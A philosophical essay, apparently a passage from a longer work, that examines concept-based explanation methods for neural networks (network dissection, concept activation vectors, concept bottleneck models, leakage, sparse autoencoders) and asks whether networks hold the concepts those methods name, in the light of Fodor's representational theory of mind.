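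The second of these points matters most for trained networks, since it allows a concept to develop gradually out of states that were not concepts. Anyone who accepts it can keep Fodor's claims that thoughts have parts and that the parts recur in other thoughts, but must give up his view that the concept CUP has no structure of its own.

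## How explanation research adopted concepts as its vocabulary, from 2017

Researchers who explain image classifiers usually have a practical question, such as why a network labelled a particular picture "zebra". A common answer used to be a saliency map, which shows how much each pixel affects the score for a label. From 2017, a growing number of researchers answered in terms of concepts instead, for instance by reporting that the network is sensitive to stripes.

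### Why highlighted pixels were not enough

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that tags a photograph of a red sports car as "positive", and a saliency map that highlights the car. The map would highlight the same pixels whether the classifier responded to a car, to something red or to something sporty, so someone who has only the map can't predict how the classifier would tag a blue sports car.

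In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) also objected that a saliency map covers only one picture, so a person who wants to know whether ears matter for the label "cat" has to look through many maps and form an impression. They added that the person cannot ask about ears in particular. Other researchers had meanwhile found that networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks, which suggests that some maps depend little on what a network has learned.

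Kim and colleagues described an interpretation of a network as a function from one vector space to another. The network's state is a point in the first space, whose axes are pixel values or the activities of units. People "work in a different vector space", whose axes are the concepts they understand. Nobody has a list of these concepts, and Kim and colleagues expected any such function to be incomplete.

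### What researchers mean by "concept"

Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) found several definitions of "concept" in use in their survey, *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*. Under the most common one, a concept is a notion that people can describe in natural language, such as EAR or FLUFFY, or a combination such as FLUFFY EAR. Another definition restricts concepts to features of the input that people can interpret and that matter to the model's decision. Under that definition, it makes no sense to report that a zebra classifier ignores the concept of stripes, because a feature the classifier ignores is not a concept.

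Researchers in symbolic AI treat concepts as logical predicates characterized by their relations to other predicates. For example, if something has a head, a person or animal is present, and if something is a dog, it is also a pet or at least an animal. Lee and colleagues think that explanation research has neglected these relations, and they want to check whether a network has learned them. In one network they discuss, the classes form a hierarchy that reflects the backgrounds they typically appear against rather than zoology.

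*Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2023) distinguishes concepts of kinds, such as SWAN, GOLD and DOTTED, from concepts of entities, meaning particular things that exist in time and space. If a network has learned to tell zebras from horses, an expert might refine the concept ZEBRA by connecting it to HORSELIKE and STRIPED. If it has learned to tell individual zebras apart, the relevant concepts might be SCAR, BLURRED STRIPES and MARE.

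This differs from the representational theory's distinction between entities and attributes, since ZEBRA and DOTTED both count as kinds. Nor do HORSELIKE and STRIPED define ZEBRA. A horse with painted stripes is both, and Fodor denied that concepts like ZEBRA have parts at all. Holmberg and colleagues do not need a definition, because they use Rudolf Carnap's notion of explication, which replaces an imprecise concept with a similar one that is more exact, simpler and more useful. "Horselike and striped" may be a good account of how a classifier sorts photographs even if it is a poor account of what people mean by "zebra".

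Papers on explanation methods that name the representational theory of mind are hard to find. Holmberg and colleagues come closest, citing Margolis and Laurence for the view that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, but they say this about people. In their scheme the network has "knowledge representations", which a human expert connects to concepts. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) lists Fodor's *The Language of Thought* and Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper among its references. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) cites Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist whose work on typical features led to the prototype view that Fodor rejected. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses Fodor, but it is about how states get their content, not how to explain outputs.

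Other researchers make similar assumptions without referring to the theory. Kim and colleagues hypothesise that concepts such as "dotted" and "striped" exist in a network as internal representations. Lee and colleagues write that an understandable model must use the same conceptual "alphabet" as people. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) describes Kim and colleagues' method as explicitly attributing symbolic representation to AI.

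The idea that people think in concepts, and that explanations for people should therefore use them, is different from the idea that networks also have concepts. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, just as a meteorologist can explain a storm in terms of fronts without supposing that the storm represents fronts. Holmberg and colleagues mainly need the first idea, but Lee and colleagues' remark about the alphabet also requires the second.

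### Network dissection

The most direct way to connect a network with human concepts is to look for a unit that responds to each one. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) automated this search. It tested every unit against 1,197 concepts, using a collection of pictures in which people had marked the pixels that belong to objects, parts, materials and so on.

The units they studied are convolutional, which means that each one looks for the same pattern everywhere in a picture and so produces a map of where it found it. For each unit, the method does the following:

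1. It records the unit's activity at every position in every picture and finds the level that the unit exceeds only 0.5% of the time.
2. It enlarges each activity map to the size of the picture and marks the region above that level.
3. It compares the marked region with the region that people labelled with a concept, say "dog", and divides the area the two share by the total area that they cover.

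If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels in all, the dog regions cover 2,000 and the overlap is 300, the score is 300 / 2,700, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04, and labelled it with the highest-scoring concept. This threshold is low, since two regions of the same size pass if they overlap by about 8%. Bau and colleagues reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them.

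They also asked people to judge the labels, using AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Raters saw 15 pictures with a unit's most active patches highlighted and said whether the label described most of them. People could interpret 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

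Bau and colleagues also tested whether concepts match individual units better than mixtures of units. They applied a random rotation to the activities of all 256 units, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones. Later layers can undo the rotation, so the network can still classify pictures exactly as before. But the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. They concluded that training had aligned concepts with individual units, and that this alignment is separate from how well the network classifies.

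That seems right, but the experiment also shows a limit of the method. On the representational theory, any physical state can carry a concept, including a pattern over many units. The rotated network still draws the same distinctions and gives the same answers, so it would be odd to say that it lost most of its concepts. The rotation moved them into patterns over many units, which a search through single units can't find.

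Dissection barely deals with combinations of concepts. In its data set, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black", but not "left" or "front", and the method gives each unit only one label. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) extended the method by searching for logical combinations of simple labels that fit a unit better than any single label. Some units responded to a sensible abstraction, such as tall structures, and others to a mix of unrelated things.

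Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about the node labelled "A&B" applies here. A researcher can describe a unit with a formula containing "and" and "not", but the formula's parts are not parts of the unit. A good match between the formula and the unit also does not show that the unit does anything, since a unit could pick out dogs perfectly without affecting the rest of the network.

### Concept activation vectors

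Kim and colleagues looked for concepts in directions rather than single units, and tested whether the output depends on them. To study stripes, for example, a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The network processes both sets, and the user records the activations in one layer. A linear probe (a small classifier trained on the network's activations) then learns to separate the two sets with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. Rotating the activations would not affect this method, because the direction would rotate with them.

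The next step is to ask what happens to the score for "zebra" if the layer's activity moves slightly in that direction. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activity in layer $l$ for picture $x$, let $h_{l,k}$ be the function that the rest of the network computes from that activity to the score for class $k$, and let $v_C^l$ be the concept vector, with length 1. The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ is the directional derivative

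$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v_C^l$$

For example, suppose the layer has two units and the vector for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one zebra picture is (0.5, 0.1), the sensitivity is 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38, so a little more stripedness would raise the zebra score. If the gradient for a second picture is (0.4, −0.5), the sensitivity is 0.24 − 0.40 = −0.16, so a little more stripedness would lower the score.

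The overall score is the share of pictures in the class for which the sensitivity is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If the sensitivity is positive for three out of four zebra pictures, the score is 0.75. The score does not depend on the size of each effect, so a concept with a tiny positive influence on every picture gets a 1, and a score of 0.75 does not mean that stripes account for 75% of the decision.

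Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. In two widely used networks, they found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Some of these tests needed as few as 30 example pictures.

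Kim and colleagues also checked their vectors by ranking pictures according to their similarity to each vector. The three pictures of stripes most similar to the "CEO" vector were all pinstripes, and the three pictures of neckties most similar to the "model women" vector all showed women. They offered these results both as confirmation that the vectors match the intended concepts and as a way of finding bias in the example pictures. The second reading seems better for the CEO vector, which picks up what photographs of chief executives have in common, including their suits, and is tied specifically to the concept CEO only by its name.

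A straight boundary may not exist. In 2022 Crabbé and van der Schaar, in *Concept Activation Regions*, gave the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its training requires it to separate the four animals, but not to separate striped animals from plain ones. If the animals form clusters at the corners of a square, with the tiger opposite the zebra and the lion opposite the cow, a straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line can separate the tiger and zebra from the lion and cow.

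Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the direction with a region, which can consist of several clusters. Their experiments indicated that regions describe where a concept's examples lie more accurately than flat boundaries do. The problem is usually less severe than in the square example, because four clusters in a layer with three or more dimensions will usually not lie in one plane, and a flat boundary can then separate them into any two groups. The problem is more serious for a concept that occurs in very many classes.

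Regions also have a drawback. Crabbé and van der Schaar score a class by the share of its pictures that produce network activity inside the concept's region. Since zebras are striped, their score for stripes could be close to 1 even if the network recognised zebras entirely by their shape. Kim and colleagues' derivative at least measures an effect on the output.

Neither method has a rule for combining concepts. A user can collect pictures of fluffy ears and get a vector for FLUFFY EAR, but nothing ensures that this vector is related to the vectors for FLUFFY and EAR. As Lee and colleagues note, the presence of both concepts does not imply the combination. For example, a picture of an animal with a fluffy tail and smooth ears contains FLUFFY and EAR but not FLUFFY EAR.

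### Concept bottleneck models

Unlike the methods above, which examine a network after training, a concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in. Its first part turns the input into a list of concept scores, and its second part predicts the output from these scores alone. Developers train the first part on inputs that people have labelled with concepts. The second part is usually simple, often a weighted sum, so the explanation of an output is a list of concepts with their scores and weights.

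Suppose a small model outputs "zebra" whenever 2 × HORSELIKE + 2 × STRIPED − 3 is above zero. A picture that scores 0.9 for HORSELIKE and 0.8 for STRIPED gets 1.8 + 1.6 − 3 = 0.4, so the model outputs "zebra". If a user sees that the picture shows a plain horse behind a fence and changes STRIPED to 0, the result is −1.2 and the model no longer outputs "zebra".

Of these methods, this one comes closest to the claim that thinking is a causal process over representations. The concept scores cause the output by design, and a user can check the effect of each one by changing it. But the process is a single step from concepts to a label, whereas Fodor's theory concerns long chains of thoughts. Changing the STRIPED score also shows only how the model depends on its concept of stripes. Holmberg and colleagues noticed that papers in this field often don't make clear whether the goal is to understand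 the model or the world it is used in.

The method for combining concepts is as weak here as elsewhere, and the binding problem recurs. The model above would also label a picture of a brown horse in front of a striped awning "zebra", since both concept scores are high and nothing records that the stripes belong to the awning.

Developers also have to choose the concepts in advance. For a model that detects melanoma in skin images, doctors might propose "clustered brown dots" and "variegated pigmentation". If the list omits something that matters, the model loses accuracy. Engineers Ireland's *Artificial intelligence researchers focus on improving models' ability to explain predictions* describes a newer method that avoids this problem by extracting the concepts a model has already learned, translating them into plain language and forcing the model to use them. Someone then has to check that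 the plain-language names match the extracted concepts.

### Adding concept vectors

If concepts are directions, an obvious way to combine them is to add them. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, made this the definition of compositionality. The vector for a combination has to be a weighted sum of the vectors for its parts:

$$R(\text{red sphere}) = w_1 R(\text{red}) + w_2 R(\text{sphere}), \qquad w_1, w_2 > 0$$

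Stein and colleagues studied concepts in CLIP, a model that represents each picture as a vector. They represented the concept RED by the average vector of all pictures of red objects, and did the same for each of three colours, three shapes and their nine combinations. The colour vectors were roughly at right angles to the shape vectors, but not to one another. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this pattern is expected when concepts combine by addition.

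Most existing methods for finding concepts without labels do not look for this pattern. One found concepts that were good at picking out the right pictures but did not combine well. Stein and colleagues therefore designed a method that finds a group of related concepts, such as the colours, removes everything in the directions of those concepts, and then searches what is left for the next group.

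The researchers measured success by training a simple linear model to predict a combination from the scores for its parts, where 1 is a perfect result. On pictures of coloured shapes, their method scored 1.000, against 0.981 for the best alternative. On pictures of birds, it scored 0.648 for combinations such as "small white bird", slightly below a standard statistical technique at 0.663, while averaging labelled examples scored 0.808. On true and false statements about three topics, even that averaging scored only 0.625. Adding concepts together therefore works very well for artificial scenes, but the evidence that it works for more natural data is modest.

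The coloured shapes were also easy because each picture showed a single object, so the binding problem could not arise. Even for one object, adding scores is not equivalent to "and". With equal weights, a bird that scores 0.5 for white and 0.5 for small gets the same total as one that scores 0.9 for white and 0.1 for small, though only the first is a plausible small white bird.

### When a concept carries extra information

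A concept bottleneck is supposed to guarantee that the model uses only the concepts on the list. In practice the concept scores often contain other information, a problem researchers call leakage. Marconato and colleagues discuss a model with two concepts, TAIL and FUR, that has to tell cats from dogs. Nearly all the animals have both, so the concepts should be useless for the task. But the scores are numbers between 0 and 1. If the model gives cats a TAIL score of about 0.97 and dogs about 0.91, its second part can use the difference to identify the species, and the resulting explanation will be that the animal is a cat because it has a tail.

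The usual check on a concept is whether its score agrees with human labels. This misses the problem, because scores of 0.97 and 0.91 both count as "has a tail".

In another example, researchers train a network to identify the shape and size of a white figure that is always in the centre. They then freeze the network and move the figure around. A second model can use the "shape" and "size" scores to predict, better than chance, whether the figure is nearer to the top right or the bottom left.

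Marconato and colleagues define the amount of leakage as the improvement that the concept scores $c$ bring to the best possible prediction of something they should not be informative about:

$$\Lambda=\max_{q}\,\mathbb{E}[\log q(y\mid c)]-\max_{r}\,\mathbb{E}[\log r(y)]$$

Here $q$ is a predictor that sees the concept scores and $r$ is one that does not. If the two positions are equally common, the best $r$ gives each a probability of 0.5, for an average log probability of log 0.5 = −0.69. If the best $q$ always gives the correct position a probability of 0.8, its average is log 0.8 = −0.22. Leakage is the difference, 0.47, out of a possible 0.69.

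One proposed repair forces every score to be 0 or 1. This works for TAIL because it removes the difference between 0.97 and 0.91. It does not help if a concept called RED also fires for certain blue objects, another example from Marconato and colleagues. Other researchers model the dependence between concepts explicitly. Marconato and colleagues recommend detecting inputs unlike those in training, such as the figures near the edge, and treating them separately.

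They also state two conditions under which a machine's concepts are aligned with a person's. In the simplest case, where the person's concepts can vary independently, each of the machine's concepts has to satisfy

$$M_j=\mu_j(G_{\pi(j)},N_j)$$

where $G_{\pi(j)}$ is a single human concept and $N_j$ is random noise. The first condition is that $M_j$ does not change as long as that one human concept stays the same, whatever happens to the others. The second is that $\mu_j$ only rises or only falls, on average, as the human concept increases. Marconato and colleagues compare this to a set of knobs, one for each human concept. Someone who turns the knob for size should see one machine score move steadily in one direction and can then call that score "size".

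The second condition is necessary because a score could depend on size alone and still be unreadable, for example if it were 0.2 for small objects, 0.9 for medium ones and 0.1 for large ones. Marconato and colleagues prove that concepts that meet both conditions do not leak. They extend the conditions to groups of concepts that belong together, such as the coordinates of a position, and to concepts that affect one another, as when heating a piece of metal changes its colour.

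The definition of leakage is stricter than an explanation requires. It measures what the best possible predictor could extract from the concept scores, but the model's own second part may not use the extra information. Vehicles always have properties besides their content. A handwritten word may show that its author was in a hurry, but this doesn't affect readers who attend only to the spelling. An explanation is misleading only if the model uses the difference between scores of 0.97 and 0.91, which one can test by setting both to 1 and checking whether the output changes.

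The conditions are also hard to apply in practice because they refer to a particular person's concepts, and a concept such as "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor but meaningless to a patient. Researchers can't directly manipulate the concepts in someone else's mind, so they have to use labels that other people provide. Marconato and colleagues accept this, and also that approximate alignment is often good enough.

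### Definitions since 2025

More recent work applies the same vocabulary to other systems and tries to define it more precisely. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) surveys research that describes parts of language models in words. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2025) distinguish two things a model can lack: representations that line up with human concepts, and an understandable function from those representations to the output. This is close to the distinction between representations and the process that operates on them.

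*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls a concept that a machine uses "alien" if nobody can translate it into concepts that a person understands. The paper conjectures that networks with general intelligence have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. It argues that research on their inner workings could hardly proceed if this were false, which is a reason to hope that the conjecture is true but not evidence for it.

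The most detailed recent definition is in Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. They call a function interpretable to a user if the user's own reasoning reaches the same results. Let $m$ be the model's function, $h$ the user's reasoning and $\tau$ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The requirement is that

$$\tau(m(x))=h(\tau(x))$$

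for every input $x$. For example, a model might look at pictures of the digits 0 and 1 and say whether the digit is even. One can run the model and translate its output, or translate the picture into "not a one" and work out that the digit is even. If the two routes always agree, the user can follow the model. If they agree only for some inputs, it is partly interpretable.

Checking this for every possible picture is impossible in practice. A picture of 10 × 10 black or white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, or about $10^{30}$. Barbiero and colleagues say that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. It is actually smaller by about fifty orders of magnitude, but still far too many to check. If the output depends only on ten yes-or-no concepts, there are 1,024 cases. This reduction works only if the concepts contain everything relevant to the output and each one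 translates correctly. If the TAIL score indicates the species without the user knowing, two animals with the same description in the user's terms can get different outputs, and the two routes no longer agree.

This requirement resembles Fodor's idea that each step in the physical description of thinking corresponds to a step in the description in terms of content. But Barbiero and colleagues took their definition of a concept from Formal Concept Analysis and Institution Theory, which are mathematical frameworks for classification and logic. On their definition, a concept pairs a set of sentences with a set of objects. The objects are all those that satisfy every sentence, and the sentences are all those true of every object. For instance, the concept RED pairs the sentence "red" with all the red things in the collection.

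On this definition, sentences that are true of the same objects must belong to the same concept. In the small collection that Barbiero and colleagues use as an illustration, the only even things are zeros, so "zero" and "even" are the same concept. Adding a 2 would separate them. But no new object could separate the concepts of the morning star and the evening star, since both are Venus. Unlike a definition in terms of objects, the representational theory counts these as two concepts, so it can explain how someone could fail to notice that they refer to the same thing.

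None of these methods distinguishes believing from wanting. Barbiero and colleagues interpret a concept score as a probability, so a RED score of 0.9 means that the object is red with probability 0.9. In the representational theory, this is more than a concept, because it has the form of a judgement about an object, held with some confidence. That may be enough for an image classifier, which has nothing resembling a goal, but it would not be enough for a system that acts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers accordingly separates the search for a system's concepts from the search for its propositional attitudes.

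Matching a network's inferences to the user's can also leave the user mistaken about what its states mean. Suppose a network has one state labelled "one" that responds to zeros and another labelled "zero" that responds to ones, and it infers "even" from the state labelled "one". It will answer every question about even numbers correctly. A translation that swaps the two labels makes all its inferences match the user's, but a user who takes the labels at face value will misunderstand every explanation. Barbiero and colleagues suggest fixing the translation before training, or using a probe afterwards to find out which state responds to which digit. Both methods require someone to supply examples of ones and zeros, because correct answers about even numbers don't reveal the mistake.

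## Whether networks have the concepts that explanations name

A person looking at a photograph of an airport sees an airplane, but a network may respond only to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. As with the saliency map of the red sports car, the pixels that activate a unit don't show which of the two it responds to. Räz gives this example in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023) and compares it to a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine raised about translation. A linguist who hears a foreign word whenever a rabbit runs past can't tell from this alone whether the word means "rabbit" or "part of a rabbit".

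If the network responds to tubes, an explanation that mentions an airplane describes the picture in the user's vocabulary but is wrong about the network. A user who believed it would be surprised when the network reacted the same way to a drainpipe.

### What has to be true for the names to fit

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, examines an argument he finds widespread in machine learning. The argument is that networks now do things that only people could do before, and people use concepts to do them, so networks must have developed the same concepts and must store them somewhere inside. He distinguishes three assumptions in it: that networks do well on complex tasks, that they learn human concepts in the process, and that single units represent those concepts.

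He would also accept that a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept applies, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the output. For example, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network would fail at sums it could do before. A concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it.

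The assumption about performance has the most support of the three. A classifier estimates how probable each label is given the input, and the best possible predictor follows from those probabilities. No one has proved in general that training finds a good estimate, since a network often has more weights than training examples, and infinitely many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly but do badly on anything new. In practice, networks do very well on images, text, speech and tables. But they sometimes succeed by a shortcut, such as telling huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, so we can't tell from a high score which features a network used.

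Freiesleben gives the example of a network that separates sweaters from shoes. The network could tell them apart by their shape, by typical details such as shoelaces, by a knitted texture that people hardly notice, or by an accident of the data set, such as the background. Any of these could produce the right answers on the test pictures.

Engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, so the network can't be relying only on accidents of its training data. This is evidence that its features are reliable, but not that they are specifically human, because the knitted texture would also carry over to new tasks. Concept activation vectors come closer to human concepts, because the user chooses the concept. But if basketballs are the only orange things among the examples, the vector for BASKETBALL may instead represent ORANGE.

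Some of the better evidence that networks have human concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game entirely by playing against itself, and its training never rewarded it for playing or representing positions as people do. In 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from the network's activations.

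Adversarial examples are evidence on the other side. They are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. Noise that people can't see makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, and a small printed patch makes classifiers label whatever is next to it as a toaster. Freiesleben argues that such attacks would be impossible if networks had learned all and only human concepts. He cites Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that some of the features behind these errors reliably predict the right label, though people don't use them. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and he speculates that far more of the useful concepts are non-human than human.

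The first half of this conclusion is well supported. But the panda example doesn't show that the network lacks the concept of a panda's shape. A network could represent both the shape and the texture but give the texture too much weight, when, as Freiesleben says, the shape should have overruled it. An explanation that mentioned only the shape would then be true but badly incomplete.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) gives a more general reason to doubt that networks have the concepts that explanations name. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate with one another, and a network in training does not have to. This argument is more convincing for image classifiers than for language models, which learn from text that people wrote in order to communicate. Keeping track of the distinctions people draw with the word "promise" helps a language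 model predict the next word in a story about a broken promise.

### Why single units are the wrong place to look

The assumption about single units has the weakest support. One method adjusts a picture until a unit is as active as possible, and a researcher then looks at what it shows. For one unit, different runs produced cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees. Freiesleben objects that people tend to find the concepts they are looking for in such strange pictures, and that the method doesn't test how the unit affects the output.

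He is no more impressed by the figures for network dissection, the method that matches units to labelled regions of pictures. Even the best units in Bau and colleagues' examples overlapped with their concepts by only about 30%. In ResNet, the network with the most matches, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, and up to 37 units matched "airplane". When researchers removed units in a follow-up study, accuracy on a class fell by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case.

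Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference, but the results don't support this guess. If the 37 units carry the same information, one would expect removing several to have little effect even if the group as a whole represents airplanes, because the network can still detect airplanes from the rest. The results do count against the idea that each concept has one unit.

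There are also reasons not to expect one unit per concept. Freiesleben and König point out that dropout, a common training technique that switches units off at random, penalises a network for relying on any one unit. In 2020 Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that made units more or less selective for particular classes. They found that discouraging selectivity could improve performance, while enforcing it made performance worse.

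The representational theory of mind does not require each concept to be carried by a single unit, since a pattern across many units can also carry one. Without that assumption, concepts are harder to find, but whether networks have them remains an open question.

### Duede on models that represent only as a whole

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) questions whether any of a network's inner parts stand for parts of the world. He distinguishes two meanings of "representation". In the functional sense, common in neuroscience and AI research, an inner state is a representation if it has identifiable effects on behaviour or helps to achieve a goal. In the relational sense, a representation corresponds to something in the system the model is about.

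Scientific models differ in how far this correspondence goes. In a simple linear regression that predicts weight from height and age, nearly every term corresponds to something researchers measured. Physicists have modelled flowing liquids with a grid that updates in time steps. Much of the grid corresponds to nothing in the liquid, yet the model as a whole reproduces the large-scale flow. Duede thinks trained networks are more like the grid. Their inputs and outputs stand for features of the world, which is enough to make the whole network a representation. But he finds no good reason to believe that its hidden units, layers or weights stand for individual aspects of what it models.

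One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the energy involved when a material forms from its elements. The researchers who built it saw that an early layer grouped the elements by their position in the periodic table, and that later layers reflected interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that they assumed what they needed to show. Each layer computes a function of the previous layer's output, which is composition in the mathematical sense, but it doesn't follow that the layers combine simple concepts into complex ones.

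Duede thinks it makes matters worse to reply that the contents are there but spread over the whole network, so that only the entire function represents any of them. Changing one weight or retraining the network would then alter what every unit contributes, so no unit would have a stable content to discover.

The argument mainly affects scientists who hope to learn about materials by looking inside the network. A user who wants to know why the network gave a certain output needs only the functional sense of representation, and Duede grants that networks trivially have representations in that sense. The point about retraining is also weaker than it looks, because two training runs may encode the same distinction in different places, and a new probe could find it in each. But Duede is right that the burden of proof lies with the researchers. To support their claim about chemistry, they could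 change the state that supposedly stands for a group of elements and check whether the predicted energy changes as chemists would expect.

### Räz on concepts as abilities

Under Räz's lower standard, having a concept means having certain abilities and requires neither mental states nor consciousness. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the collection of things it applies to, from its meaning. A network has the extension if its activity patterns sort instances correctly. Having the meaning also involves representing some of the inferences the concept supports, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur.

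Räz thinks there is evidence that networks go beyond extensions. Researchers using network dissection found a unit for airplanes in a network trained to label only scenes, such as "hangar" and "airfield". The unit helped the network recognise more than one kind of scene. He takes this as a sign that the network had learned how airplanes relate to hangars and airfields.

This is a modest version of the view, held by Dummett and Kenny, that concepts are abilities. It makes the dispute about airplanes and shiny tubes testable. Räz suggests combining several methods and using artificial pictures. Someone could generate pictures of wingless metal tubes and of dull, patterned airplanes, and see which activate the unit.

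The account inherits the weakness of the abilities view in that it explains little about what happens inside a network on a given occasion. A network might be able to sort airplanes from other things and still label a particular picture "airfield" because of the grass. Räz's tests could justify calling an inner state AIRPLANE, but one would also have to show that the state affected an output before using AIRPLANE to explain that output.

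### How sparse autoencoders look for features

If concepts are patterns over many units and nobody has a list of them, researchers need a way to find the patterns without labels. Many assume that a layer can hold more features than it has units, as long as only a few occur at once. This is called superposition. In the usual version, each feature has its own direction, and the layer's activity is the sum of the features present. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to recover the features from that sum.

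The researcher first runs a language model on a large amount of text and records the activity of one layer, a list of numbers $x$, at each token (a word or piece of a word). The autoencoder then turns $x$ into a much longer list $z$ and tries to reconstruct $x$ from it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives the two steps as

$$z=\sigma(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=zW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

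where the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ are what the autoencoder learns, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that typically sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, also called a latent. Training rewards the autoencoder for making $\hat{x}$ close to $x$.

Because $z$ is so long, the autoencoder could reconstruct $x$ in many ways, most of them meaningless. A sparsity constraint narrows the choice. Some autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest entries and set the others to zero, while others are trained with a penalty on the sum of all the entries. In one typical setting, at most 32 entries can be nonzero at any given token and $z$ is 64 times as long as $x$, so a layer with 1,000 units would get 64,000 features.

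Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has directions for RED, (1, 0), CUP, (0, 1), and RED CUP, (0.6, 0.8). It can represent the activity (3, 4) as 3 of RED plus 4 of CUP, or as 5 of RED CUP, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The sparsity constraint favours the second, which uses one feature instead of two and whose coefficients sum to 5 instead of 7. If red cups are common in the data, training therefore favours giving them their own feature. But on Fodor's theory the thought of a red cup has to contain RED and CUP, so sparsity doesn't reliably pick out the parts that his theory requires.

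*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that researchers who use these autoencoders already assume that features are rarely active and combine by addition. Those who keep only the largest entries also assume that a feature is not usually both weak and important.

The features have no names, so researchers collect the passages in which a feature is most active and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. To score the description, they give it to a language model along with passages in which certain words are marked, and ask whether those words activate the feature. The description counts as good if the answers are mostly right.

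In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models, and extracted up to 34 million features. One was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers held this feature at a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. By Freiesleben's standard this was better evidence than most, since the feature was active for relevant inputs and also affected the output.

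### Whether the features are the model's concepts

The Golden Gate Bridge was a favourable case. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gave two scores to each feature of autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of Google models. Both scores use the words that the feature's direction most promotes. The input score measures how well these words match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes with the feature turned up. Features with high output scores were much better for steering the model, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the intended concept.

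A feature can be active whenever a topic comes up without doing much to make the model write about it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) concerns this difference between a label taken from a feature's most active contexts and what the feature causes. A feature with little effect on the topic of the output may still matter for some other part of the processing, but a label that describes only the input doesn't explain the output.

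It is unsettled whether sparse autoencoders outperform simpler methods. A 2025 benchmark called AxBench found that simple baselines steered language models better than sparse autoencoders did, but *Steering LLMs?* argues that autoencoders can outperform such baselines. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the features in a language model's own layers are almost as easy to interpret as those found by sparse autoencoders. How well a method steers is only indirect evidence about a model's concepts, because a push in only roughly the right direction can change what the model writes about.

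In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random starting values. For one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. Autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than those that kept a fixed number of features active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

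Someone who believes the model has a definite set of concepts could reply that each autoencoder found a different part of that set. That may be true of some features. But as the red cup example shows, two autoencoders could also divide the same activity differently and both reconstruct it well. According to the representational theory, a thought has definite parts, and good reconstruction can't establish what they are.

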